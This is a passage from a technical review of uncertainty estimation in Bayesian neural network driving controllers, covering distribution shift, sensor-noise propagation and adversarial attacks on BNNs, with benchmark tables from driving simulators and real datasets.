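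The approach needs a separate estimate of the car's state between camera and controller, which an end-to-end network such as PilotNet does not produce. With such an estimate, conformal prediction could replace the 91.2% with a chosen figure by widening the candidate set until it contains the true state throughout, say, 99% of calibration drives. If the theorem's other conditions held, at least 99% of new drives under the same conditions would then be safe. The calibration drives would have to come from a car that already used the widened set, because acting on riskier candidates changes where the car goes. This is circular, because the drives used to choose the set's width would themselves depend on that width. Binny tries to resolve a similar circularity by repeated calibration.

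## Behaviour under distribution shift

A BNN is useful as a warning system if predictions from its weight samples agree on images like those in training and disagree on others. Tests of this idea address three questions that papers often conflate: whether uncertainty rises when conditions change, whether it rises on the images where the controller errs, and whether the controller still drives well.

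Suppose a controller trained in sunshine meets snow. If disagreement doubles on every image but the car keeps to its lane, the measure has detected the snow, but all its warnings are false alarms. If disagreement rises only in two bends where the car leaves the road, average disagreement hardly changes, but the warnings are useful. A controller that copes well with snow may show no rise in disagreement, which is the best result for a passenger but would count as a failure in a test of shift detection.

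### When disagreement grows away from the data

Bayes' rule does not guarantee that posterior samples disagree on unfamiliar images. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) give a counterexample in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Suppose a model allows only two steering functions, g and h, which differ on every image. A few recordings are enough to rule out h. The posterior then puts all its probability on g, so its samples agree on every image, including images of snow when the recordings contained none.

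Disagreement does grow with distance under some priors. The standard example is a Gaussian process with a kernel (the function that sets how strongly the outputs for two inputs are correlated) that depends only on the distance d between inputs:

k = exp(−d² / 2l²)

where l is a length scale. After one noise-free observation, the variance at distance d is 1 − k². It is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at distance l and 0.98 at distance 2l. With more data, the variance is a constant minus a sum of kernel terms, which resembles an estimate of how densely the training data cover that region. Uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near the data.

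ReLU networks lack this property. With infinitely many units per layer, a BNN becomes a Gaussian process, so its uncertainty has an exact formula. For one hidden layer, the prior variance of the output is

σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) · (σ_b² + σ_w²|x|²/m)

where |x|² is the sum of the squared pixel values, m is the number of pixels, and σ_w² and σ_b² set the prior variances of the weights and constants. Halving the brightness of every pixel cuts the part that depends on the image to a quarter. The posterior variance can't exceed the prior variance, so the uncertainty of a night image has a lower ceiling than that of a daylight image, even if the controller has never driven at night. If the network first rescales brightness so that mid-grey becomes zero, fog has this effect instead of darkness.

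D'Angelo and Henning also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small finite networks and found uncertainty patterns close to those of the infinite networks. Poor approximation is therefore not the only reason BNNs miss unfamiliar inputs. Networks with cosine units instead of ReLUs did behave like the distance-based kernel, but only in examples with very few input dimensions. The resemblance to a density estimate probably does not hold for inputs with many dimensions, such as camera images.

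They also argue that good generalisation can conflict with high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. On data that followed a repeating curve, a prior that assumed repetition had about half the test error of the distance-based prior (0.014 against 0.029), but it also stayed confident far beyond the data. Similarly, a controller that has learned to follow lane edges in any weather should be confident in snow. Its low disagreement is appropriate if the learned rule still holds there and dangerous if it doesn't, and disagreement alone cannot show whether the rule holds.

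### Weights that the training data never constrained

Accurate Bayesian inference can also make predictions worse. In the long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs on CIFAR-10 photographs, the BNN was more accurate than an ordinary network on familiar images, but on heavily pixelated ones its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, attribute this loss to weights that the training data did not constrain.

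Suppose the car's bonnet keeps 400 pixels of every training image black, and the network's first layer is fully connected. The weights on those pixels always multiply zero. They cannot affect the fit, so Bayes' rule leaves them with their prior distribution. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 and low sun raises the 400 pixels to half brightness, the input to each unit changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of

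√400 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1

Each weight sample passes a different random change on to the next layer. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, so sunlight on the bonnet has no effect.

Any fixed linear relation between pixels causes the same problem. Suppose an engineer trains on greyscale recordings, stored with equal red, green and blue values, and the car later uses a colour camera. Training determines the sum of the weights on the three colours but not the differences between them. If red rises by δ and green falls by δ, the unit's input changes by δ(w_red − w_green), and w_red − w_green still has its full prior spread. Convolutional layers use the same weights everywhere, so they are less sensitive to black pixels in one part of the image, but a relation that holds in every small patch, such as equal colour values, still affects them.

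Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to handwritten digits. The noise harmed the BNN but not the ordinary network when added along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. It harmed both about equally when added along the 50 directions of greatest variation. The BNNs did comparatively well when digits were shifted or rotated, changes that tend to preserve linear relations. One BNN did no better than guessing on digits altered by fog or extra brightness, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

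Ensembles avoid the problem because each member is trained in the ordinary way, with weight decay. Dropout only modifies that training, so it is largely protected too. Mean-field inference is protected only in some cases. Its KL penalty pulls weights that don't affect the fit back to the prior, so weights on black pixels would keep their full spread. With the greyscale recordings, however, the data tightly constrain the sum of the colour weights, and the independence assumption then narrows the spread of their differences too.

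In Michelmore and colleagues' 2019 controllers, the layers that process pixels have fixed weights, so sunlight on the bonnet could not activate a randomly sampled weight attached to a pixel. The problem could still arise in the later layers if a feature that was zero on every training image becomes active in snow, because the sampled weights attached to it may still have their prior spread. This mainly concerns the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo version, though its short chain may not have covered the whole prior.

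Random weights on newly active inputs harm steering, but they can also improve the warning because they push the samples' predictions in different directions, which increases disagreement. An ensemble that ignores those inputs steers more steadily, but none of its members reacts to whatever has appeared there.

Izmailov and colleagues therefore propose a compromise in which the first-layer weights have a prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training images, I is the identity matrix and ε is very small. The prior is so narrow in directions where the training images never varied that little random spread remains. This brought the BNN's accuracy under shift close to that of ensembles, although ordinary training still did better on photographs with altered contrast. But a narrow prior also removes disagreement in those directions, which could weaken a warning.

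### Benchmarks on corrupted and unfamiliar images

The usual recommendation to use ensembles for shifted data goes back to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), in which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the corruption grew. Fitting a correction factor on images like the training data gave good calibration on similar images but not on strongly corrupted ones. Ensembles did best under strong corruption, and five members gave most of the benefit.

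Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks to check whether ensembles performed better only because they have more weights. This did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. They also tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images that contained no digits, and most methods gave confident predictions. A method can therefore become suitably less confident on a blurred digit but still assign high confidence to an image that contains no digit.

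Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, later reported that epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large networks, and sometimes when there was little training data, where theory predicts the opposite. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests this may be because a single large network behaves like an average of many separately trained networks, which would make the members of an ensemble differ less. For example, if the outputs of separately trained networks have a standard deviation of 4 degrees, ensemble members that each average 16 such networks have a standard deviation of 1 degree.

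In that study, larger groups were worse at distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. Christensen and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger networks recognised unfamiliar images better even though their mutual information was lower. Mutual information fell in both studies, but its effect on detection differed, so an engineer who enlarges a controller has to retest its warnings.

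Bayesian methods look better at detection when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained on at most 5,000 images and found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding scores from ordinary networks. This is compatible with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that BNNs can be less accurate than ordinary networks when data are scarce, since detection and accuracy are separate measures.

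### New cities and weather in real driving data

*Shifts* (2021) provides evidence from real cars on all three questions. Its driving data are 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. The networks predict where other vehicles will go in the last five seconds of each scene, but they do not steer. They trained on dry days in Moscow, and the final test added scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, as well as rain and snow.

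Predictions got worse under distribution shift. For an ensemble of five simple recurrent networks, the average distance between predicted and actual positions rose from 1.03 to 1.30 metres.

The ensemble's uncertainty was still informative about its errors. One can measure this by replacing predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain, and plotting the average error that remains. If uncertainty were unrelated to error, the area under this curve would be 0.54 metres, half the average error on the whole test set, but the ensemble's area was 0.26 metres.

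The same uncertainty was barely better than guessing at telling shifted scenes from familiar ones, with the baselines' AUC between 51% and 53%. *Shifts* suggests that vehicles' future movement is so uncertain everywhere that new conditions add little uncertainty. For example, a busy junction in Moscow may be harder to predict than an empty street in Ann Arbor.

The choice of measure also depends on whether the goal is to detect shifted data or to find errors. In a weather-forecasting task from the same collection, mutual information distinguished shifted from familiar data with an AUC of 83%, compared with 67% for predictive entropy. Predictive entropy was slightly better at finding errors. These results come from ensembles of decision trees, but they are consistent with the definitions of the two measures.

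De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, detected the shift in the driving data much better, without using disagreement. They trained an extra module to predict the second half of a vehicle's recorded movement from the first half. Since the true second half is already known, the module can compute its error immediately. They used the size of the error's gradient at the last layer as the score, which reached an AUC of 71%, compared with 51% for the error itself.

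The method recognises new conditions better than the ensembles, but an AUC for detecting a new city does not measure whether warnings coincide with wrong predictions. De Vita and colleagues also report that the score was better than other methods that learn from unlabelled data at detecting collisions one second ahead in a highway simulator.

### Warnings before simulated failures

Grewal and colleagues ran the largest test on PilotNet, using the Udacity simulator and 265 failures in which the car left the track. One benchmark used extreme weather or lighting, such as snow at night, another used milder rain, fog and snow, and the third used faulty networks driving in sunshine. Every network that supplied uncertainty was trained on more than 32,000 sunny images.

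They set the alarm thresholds in four steps:

1. Record the variance of the predicted steering angles on every image of a normal, sunny drive.
2. Keep the highest variance in each time window.
3. Fit a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, to these values.
4. Set the threshold so that the fitted curve puts only a small share of normal windows above it.

That share was 1% for dropout and 0.1% for ensembles. The procedure needs no examples of failures. But Grewal and colleagues tried several shares and several network settings, then reported the combinations that did best on the test drives, so the published results are somewhat optimistic.

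Recall is the share of failures with a warning in the window before them, and precision is the share of warnings that are correct. The main score, F3, combines them with much more weight on recall:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

A monitor that catches every failure but raises three false alarms for each correct one scores 0.77, even though a driver would probably soon ignore it. The table shows results averaged over the three benchmarks. SelfOracle reconstructs camera images, and ThirdEye uses maps of the image areas that most affect the steering.

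| Method | Precision | Recall | F3 | Recall 1 s before | Recall 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 samples | 37% | 92% | 76% | 98% | 83% |
| Dropout, 128 samples | 36% | 88% | 74% | 97% | 80% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90% | 100% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79% | 96% | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 84% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 94% | 64% |
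| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | 93% | 82% |

Dropout and ensembles caught a similar share of failures, but nearly two-thirds of dropout's warnings were false. The F3 scores of dropout and SelfOracle did not differ significantly, so the claim that Bayesian methods beat earlier monitors holds mainly for ensembles. In extreme weather, the ensembles' precision was only 42% with five or ten members, but 100% with fifty.

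Recall was much lower in moderate weather than in extreme weather, which the averages do not show. In extreme weather, all three ensembles detected every failure three seconds ahead. In moderate weather, recall three seconds ahead fell to 70% with five or fifty members and 79% with ten. Recall for dropout with 32 samples fell from 100% one second ahead to 63%. Moderate weather is also the harder case for a driver, since many people who would not trust a car in a night-time snowstorm would trust it in light rain.

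More dropout samples did not help, probably because sampling error was not the main problem. If the sampled angles are roughly normal, the relative error of their variance is about √(2/(T − 1)), or 25% for 32 samples and 13% for 128. The true variance can differ between ordinary images by far more than that. If the standard deviation of the true variances across images equals their mean, going from 32 to 128 samples reduces the spread of the estimates by only about 4%. Extra samples cannot separate sunny images from dangerous ones if the true variances of the two groups overlap.

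Grewal and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of dropout rate and sample number, so chance differences in training could account for the small fall in F3 from 76% to 74%. The fall is not evidence that more samples harm performance.

It is less clear whether the uncertainty responded to errors or just to unfamiliar weather. The paper defines false alarms as those raised on normal, sunny drives, but when discussing the results it describes precision as measured in anomalous conditions. If the false alarms come from sunny drives, a monitor that only recognised snow could get a perfect score. If they come from drives in bad weather, high precision means that the ensembles' uncertainty stayed below the threshold while the car kept to the road, which is a much stronger result. The constant 100% recall in extreme weather would fit a simple weather detector, but the falling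 recall in moderate weather suggests that the car's position also mattered.

The experiments with faulty networks involve no new weather, but they test something different from what the paper suggests. The failures come from recordings made for earlier work, in which other copies of PilotNet were steering. The ensembles and dropout networks had no faults and were run on those recordings afterwards, so their disagreement could not reflect faults inside the network that was driving. It more likely rose because the car had drifted into positions that are rare in training. Such a signal is useful for a separate monitor, but these experiments do not show whether a controller can recognise its own faults.

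### Choosing a plan when the models disagree

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used disagreement between the networks in an ensemble to choose where to drive. Each network estimates the log-probability that an expert driver would follow a given path, and the variance of these estimates across the networks measures uncertainty. The worst-case version of their planner scores each path by the lowest estimate from any network and picks the path with the highest score.

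Suppose one network gives a sharp turn a log-probability of −1 and a gentle turn −3, while another gives them −9 and −4. With only the first network, the planner would choose the sharp turn. With both, the worst-case scores are −9 for the sharp turn and −4 for the gentle turn, so the planner chooses the gentle turn. The variance is 16 for the sharp turn but only 0.25 for the gentle turn. Choosing a path on which the networks agree therefore also lowers the uncertainty that would trigger a warning.

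The planner was trained in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested on roads with features that the town lacked. The table shows the share of trips completed without an accident or traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest score from any network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
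| Ensemble, worst-case score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The planner that relies on the most optimistic network uses the same ensemble as the last two planners, so extra networks alone do not explain the improvement. Standard errors are as high as 14 percentage points for unusual turns, so the differences there are uncertain. The gain over a single network is clearer on roundabouts, but the best planner still failed on more than half of the trips.

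Filos and colleagues also recorded uncertainty four seconds before 50 crashes of each method. The ensemble's variance was a useful indicator of a coming crash, but the probability from a single network was not. An adaptive version of the planner hands control to an expert (CARLA's autopilot in the experiments) when the variance passes a threshold, then trains on the expert's driving. Success rates on the hardest roads rose with the number of demonstrations, but the method needs many and can forget what it learned earlier.

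The threshold for asking for help came from crashes on the same kinds of unfamiliar road. Developers would have to set a real car's threshold before it encountered such roads, which is harder. Thresholds fitted on normal driving, as in the Udacity study, avoid this problem but don't determine what share of failures the car will miss.

### One training track and several test tracks

In *Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence*, Kumari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how well a BNN generalises after training on a single track. Their controller steers a car in the racing simulator TORCS using distances from lidar, a laser sensor, instead of camera images. After learning from a conventional controller's laps of one track, it completed a lap of a similar 7-kilometre track at 60 mph without leaving the road.

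On more winding tracks, a person took over when the coefficient of variation of the predicted steering (its standard deviation divided by its mean) stayed beyond a threshold of 3 for 50 simulation steps. Those steps last a tenth of a second, in which a car at 60 mph travels 2.7 metres. The person took over at one hairpin bend on one track and at several on another.

The coefficient of variation is a poor measure of uncertainty for steering because it divides by the mean. Suppose the samples have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The coefficient is 2% in a bend where the average command is 5 degrees, but 20% on a nearly straight road where the average is 0.5 degrees. The paper's formula expresses the coefficient as a percentage, so a threshold of 3 would trigger a takeover on the straight road but not in the bend, even though the samples vary equally in both.

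The takeovers at hairpins suggest that uncertainty rose on unfamiliar bends, but Kumari and colleagues do not report whether the car would have crashed without the takeovers, or how often the measure missed a failure. They also left to future work a comparison with the controllers from an earlier study, *Vehicle lateral control using Machine Learning for automated vehicle guidance* (2023). In that study, an ordinary neural network crashed before completing 10% of a new track, while a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, finished it. Good driving on a new track is therefore not enough to show that Bayesian weights help.

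### Large driving models and real roads

Disagreement between weight samples is harder to obtain from current driving models. According to *Mimir* (2025), ensembles for detecting shift require training several models, which makes deployment much more expensive. One alternative is to compare several plans from one model. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) generated 128 candidate paths for each moment of driving in CARLA. A simple safety rule based on these candidates raised the driving score by 1.7%.

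Variation between plans from a model with fixed weights can miss uncertainty about the weights. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared this variation with the variation caused by changing the weights, using large models that control robot arms. They added small random changes to selected weight matrices of a trained model and measured how much its actions changed. Each change was a product of two thin matrices, so a rank-4 change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 33,000 random numbers instead of 17 million.

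Making random changes to the model detected failures better than repeatedly sampling actions under every shift tested in simulation, and it gave a competitive signal on a real robot with an unfamiliar object. The method needs no retraining, so it could suit driving models too. But the size of the changes is chosen freely rather than taken from a posterior learned from data, and the model has to run again for each change.

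Other monitors for driving models do not estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a model's planned path matches the manoeuvre in its written reasoning. A model that misreads an unfamiliar scene could describe and plan the same wrong manoeuvre, which this check would not catch. *AutoAgent0* (2026) includes a monitor that combines the entropy of the scores for 32 candidate paths with the gap between the top two scores. The paper describes the result as a heuristic, not a calibrated probability of failure.

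*AutoAgent0* tests driving on 80 pairs of simulated routes, each with a familiar and an altered version. According to the paper, the difference in driving score between the two versions can mislead. A system that drops from 90 to 70 loses more points than one that drops from 50 to 45, but it drives better on both versions.

*EponaX* (2026) reports about 240 kilometres of driving on real roads in Shanghai with a large end-to-end model, by day and night and in rain. Safety drivers intervened 12 times, or about five times per 100 kilometres, and the team recorded what prompted each intervention. The intervention rate measures how well the model drives but doesn't show whether an uncertainty measure would have predicted the interventions. Records like these could be used to test that, but 12 interventions are too few for a precise estimate. If an alarm had come before 10 of them, the 95% confidence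 interval for its recall would run from 52% to 98%.

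## Behaviour under sensor noise and deliberate perturbation

Sensor noise can degrade the image of a road that was well covered in the controller's training. Unlike a change of weather, noise can occur without anything new in the scene, so the spread between predictions from different weight samples may not increase.

### Why weight samples can agree on a corrupted image

Suppose the correct steering angle is 2x degrees, where x is the difference in brightness between the two sides of the image. After training, the factor has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of only 0.05 across weight samples. On one image the true x is 1, but noise makes the camera record 1.5. The samples then steer at 3 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 0.075 degrees, while the correct angle is 2 degrees. With a tolerance of half a degree around the average, decision confidence is practically 1, because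 every sample receives the same wrong x.

The spread of the network's predictions can rise if the noise is strong enough to make the image look unlike anything in training. Noise of a strength seen in training does not raise the spread, although it can cause the same steering error.

### Learning the noise from recordings

One remedy is to give the network a second output. In the design of Kendall and Gal, each weight sample predicts both a steering angle ŷ and a noise variance σ² for the image. Training minimises

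½ exp(−s) (y − ŷ)² + ½ s, where s = log σ²

The network outputs the log variance s instead of σ² so that the loss never divides by zero. Images need no uncertainty labels, because the network learns the variance by minimising the loss. For a steering error of 4 degrees, the loss is 8 if the predicted variance is 1, 1.9 if it is 16, and 2.8 if it is 256. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, which is 16 here. The factor exp(−s) also gives errors less weight on images for which the network predicts high noise, so bad recordings distort the steering less.

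The predictive variance for a new image uses the average of the predicted σ² over the weight samples instead of the constant 1/τ. In the brightness example, if the recordings contained noise in x with a standard deviation of 0.5, the network could learn a noise level of up to 1 degree, so an error of 1 degree would be unsurprising.

For a controller with steering bins, Kendall and Gal put a normal distribution on each bin's score, with a standard deviation that the network predicts. They run the network once, draw sets of scores from these distributions, apply softmax to each set and average the results.

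A learned variance is limited by the recordings used to train it. If a camera develops a fault that training never included, the network extrapolates the variance from the same corrupted image it uses to steer. Adding a variance output also requires changing and retraining the network.

### Passing a known noise variance through the layers

Loquercio and colleagues start from the camera instead. Its noise variance is often available from the data sheet, or an engineer can measure it. They treat the recorded image as the true image plus Gaussian noise that is independent in every pixel, and carry that noise to the output by assumed density filtering. This technique replaces every number inside the network with a mean and a variance:

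1. At a linear layer, a unit with weights w_i and inputs of mean μ_i and variance v_i gets the mean Σ w_i μ_i, plus its constant, and the variance Σ w_i² v_i.
2. At a ReLU layer, the method computes the exact mean and variance of the output for a Gaussian input, then treats the output as Gaussian too.
3. After the last layer, the pass returns a steering angle μ_t and a propagated variance v_t.
4. The controller repeats the pass with T dropout masks. The total variance is the average of the v_t plus the variance of the μ_t.

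The arithmetic is similar to that of single-pass methods for weight uncertainty, but the variance starts in the pixels. Dropout still supplies the weight samples, so repeated passes are still needed.

Take an output layer with two inputs, whose means are 3 and 1 and whose noise variances are both 0.5. The weights are 2 and −1. With both inputs switched on, the steering angle is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 degrees and the propagated variance is 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. If dropout switches off the second input, the angle is 6 degrees and the variance is 2. Suppose three of four passes keep both inputs and one drops the second:

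- The average propagated variance is (3 × 2.5 + 2) / 4 = 2.375.
- The angles 5, 5, 5 and 6 have a variance of 0.1875.
- The total is 2.56, a standard deviation of 1.6 degrees.

The spread between passes alone would have given 0.43 degrees.

In this linear layer the noise does not affect the angles themselves, but with a ReLU unit it can. If the unit's input has a mean of 0 and no noise, its output is 0. With a noise variance of 1, the unit is active half the time, and its output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Suppose the next weight is 5 in half of the samples and 3 in the other half. Without noise, every sample gives 0, but with noise their means are 2.0 and 1.2. Noise can therefore increase the disagreement between weight samples, which Loquercio and colleagues consider an advantage over methods that compute the two parts separately.

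### Results on real steering data

Loquercio and colleagues tested the method on about 70,000 images from the Udacity dataset, which comes from a real car, not the Udacity simulator. They trained the small DroNet network on five of the six recording sessions and tested it on the remaining one. All methods that sample used 20 passes, and the assumed noise variance was 2 greyscale levels, a typical value for that type of camera. They scored each predicted variance σ² by the negative log-likelihood:

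½ log σ² + (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²)

Lower scores are better. The formula penalises large errors made with a small variance, and also variances that are needlessly large.

| Method | Needs special training? | Root mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout alone | Yes | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Noise propagation alone, with fixed weights | Yes | 0.10 | −0.89 |
| Learned variance with dropout | Yes | 0.11 | −1.1 |
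| Noise propagation with dropout | No | 0.09 | −1.0 |

Explained variance, the share of the variation in human steering that the predictions account for, was 0.83 for dropout alone, 0.81 for the combined method and 0.75 for learned variance. Loquercio and colleagues describe noise propagation alone as performing similarly to learned variance. The combined method steers almost as accurately as dropout and comes close to learned variance on likelihood. It also needs no retraining, which is a practical advantage for anyone who already has a working controller.

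The likelihood scores look weaker next to a simple baseline that the study did not include, which gives every image the same standard deviation of 0.09, equal to the typical error. By the formula above, this baseline scores log 0.09 + 0.5 = −1.9, better than all four methods. If the published scores include the constant ½ log 2π, which the formula omits, the baseline scores −1.0, the same as the combined method. The baseline has a slight advantage because its standard deviation comes from the test errors. Even so, the table gives little evidence that the combined method assigns high variance to the images with large errors, as it must to give useful warnings.

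The examples from Loquercio and colleagues are more encouraging. Variance was low on well-lit images of straight road and high on images with strong differences in light. But images of straight road were also the most common in training, so the examples do not show whether variance was higher because of noise or unfamiliarity.

Results on other tasks show why noise propagation needs weight samples too. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, noise propagation alone had a negative log-likelihood of 15.2, compared with 4.79 for dropout and 2.65 for the combination. The method also helped a simulated drone whose network predicted corrections to a model of the drone's flight. The drone ignored any correction whose uncertainty exceeded five times the average on held-out data. This reduced tracking error from 0.255 to 0.234 on a figure-of-eight course and from 0.086 to 0.084 on a circle. The network took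 measurements of motion and thrust as input, not images.

### When the assumed noise is wrong

A camera's noise can change with temperature, and it usually grows in the dark, when the camera amplifies a weaker signal. Loquercio and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise of three strengths to the steering images while keeping the noise variance in their method fixed at 0.01. The table gives the log-likelihood, so higher is better.

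| Method | True variance 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout alone | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Noise propagation alone | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Learned variance with dropout | 0.99 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Noise propagation with dropout, assuming 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

They conclude that their method degrades gradually and handles increasing noise better than the other methods. The results support this only at the highest noise level. At a noise level of 0.05, the method ties for last place, and its score falls by 0.84 from the lowest noise level to the highest, compared with 0.64 for dropout alone. The learned variance falls the most, by 1.10, as expected for an estimate fitted to cleaner images.

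If the assumed variance is ten times too small, the propagated variance of a linear network is also ten times too small. Any further rise in uncertainty must come from the spread between weight samples or from changes in which units are active. A controller could reduce this error by updating the assumed variance from the camera's current settings.

The noise in this test was also severe. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.1 is a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 80 of the 255 grey levels.

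### Glare, dirt, blur and dropped frames

Real camera faults are rarely independent from pixel to pixel. Suppose a controller shrinks its input by averaging blocks of 100 pixels, each with a noise variance of 2. If the noise is independent, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.14 grey levels. But if all 100 pixels share the same error, as when glare brightens them together, averaging does not reduce it. The standard deviation stays at 1.4 grey levels, ten times what the independence assumption predicts. Convolutional layers also combine neighbouring pixels, so assuming independence can lead to the same mistake inside the network.

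Under strong glare, an over-exposed pixel reads 255 in every exposure, whatever the scene behind it, so its measured noise is zero even though the image has lost the most information there.

Dirt on the lens hides the same patch in every image. Noise propagation could represent this with a very large variance for the covered pixels, but only if another method has located the dirt. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which changes edges strongly and flat areas hardly at all, so the error depends on the scene. Blur that averages nine pixels also cuts the variance of independent noise to a ninth, so an estimator that measured noise from small differences between pixels would give a lower noise estimate even as the lane markings faded.

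If the camera drops frames and the software repeats the last good image, no pixel is noisy, so every uncertainty measure returns the same value as before. At 30 mph and 30 frames per second, after ten repeated frames the controller is steering by an image taken 4.5 metres back. Checking each image's capture time would detect this fault far more reliably than any distribution over weights or pixels.

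### Observation noise in the 2019 driving work

The 2019 framework of Michelmore and colleagues includes sensor noise by defining the controller's input as a noisy image of the car's true situation. The preprint lists robustness to observation noise, weather and location among the things the framework can evaluate, and its conclusion says the experiments demonstrated this. However, the experiments cover only an obstacle on a straight road and a roundabout in several kinds of weather, and none varies the noise separately.

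In the abstract of the 2020 ICRA version, Michelmore and colleagues also call for safety guarantees that account for sensor noise, but they mention no noise experiment. In the thesis *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety*, Falconmore (2022), formerly Michelmore, groups the driving results under the same two headings, probabilistic safety and collision avoidance.

An engineer could use the framework to test a controller under sensor noise by adding noise of a chosen strength to every simulated image and estimating probabilistic safety from complete drives. By the sampling bound, 738 drives per noise level would be enough to estimate it to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. The weather tests can't replace this test because rain changes the appearance of the whole scene.

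### Perturbations chosen by an adversary

Random noise partly cancels itself out, whereas an adversary can choose changes that all push the steering the same way. Suppose a controller uses greyscale images of 64 × 48 pixels, as the 2019 controllers did, and changing any one pixel from black to white would move the steering 0.1 degrees left or right. If each pixel changes by 2/255 of full brightness in a random direction, the steering typically moves by 0.04 degrees. If an adversary chooses the direction of each change to steer the car left, it moves by 2.4 degrees. The adversary's effect is √3072, or about 55, times larger, so a variance computed for random noise gives no useful limit on the effect of an attack.

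A gradient-based attack finds these directions from the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and is usually much stronger.

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, give a theoretical reason to expect BNNs to resist such attacks. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and they call this part the data manifold. If a network makes no errors anywhere on the manifold, its loss is flat along it, so a small harmful change has to leave the manifold, in directions where the training data do not constrain the network.

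The greyscale recordings that harmed BNNs under distribution shift are an example, because they do not constrain the difference d between the red and green weights. In a linear controller, an attack that raises red by ε and lowers green by ε changes the steering by dε, so a single network with a large d is vulnerable. In a BNN with a prior centred on zero, the posterior gives d and −d the same probability, so the effects cancel and the average steering does not change. However, the sampled networks' steering predictions spread out, which would raise the variance and could trigger a warning.

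Bortolussi and colleagues prove this cancellation for infinitely wide BNNs, where the network becomes a Gaussian process. The average prediction is then a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training image. If the manifold is a flat subspace, a small step at right angles to it leaves each kernel value unchanged to first order, so the average prediction's gradient in that direction is zero.

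The proof requires averaging over the exact posterior, and full protection also requires almost no error on the manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only gradient-based attacks and that an approximate posterior may offer less protection. They also point out that the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient. A tiny but nonzero gradient can therefore still direct an attack at full strength. In driving, the proof may also not cover a false lane marking painted on the road, because the resulting image is realistic and need not leave the manifold.

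In one set of experiments, ordinary training left larger gradients off the manifold than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did, and the gradients shrank as the networks became wider. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, projected gradient descent attacks failed on 86% of images for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 51% for mean-field inference and 33% for an ordinary network.

### Attacks on practical networks

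Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, do not dispute the theorem, but they found that the experiments behind such claims had used faulty attacks. They examined the code for an earlier version of the digit results and identified three problems:

- The attack averaged the gradients of separate weight samples, when it should have followed the gradient of the loss for the averaged prediction, which is what the BNN actually uses.
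- Some scores were so large that the computer returned gradients of zero, so the attack had no direction to follow.
- The code applied softmax twice. With ten categories, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, which distorts the loss that the attack tries to raise.

After they corrected these errors, accuracy under projected gradient descent fell from the reported 97% to 2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 94% to 0.1% for mean-field inference. The correction does not directly refute the 86% and 51% in the later paper by Bortolussi and colleagues, which are different figures. But that paper's attack formula still averages the gradients of separate samples, so at least one of the objections applies to it.

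Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks. The attacker knew the whole model and could draw weight samples from it. The table shows the accuracy of a four-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and on pictures of clothing, where the limit was 0.1.

| Method | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, attacked |
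|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
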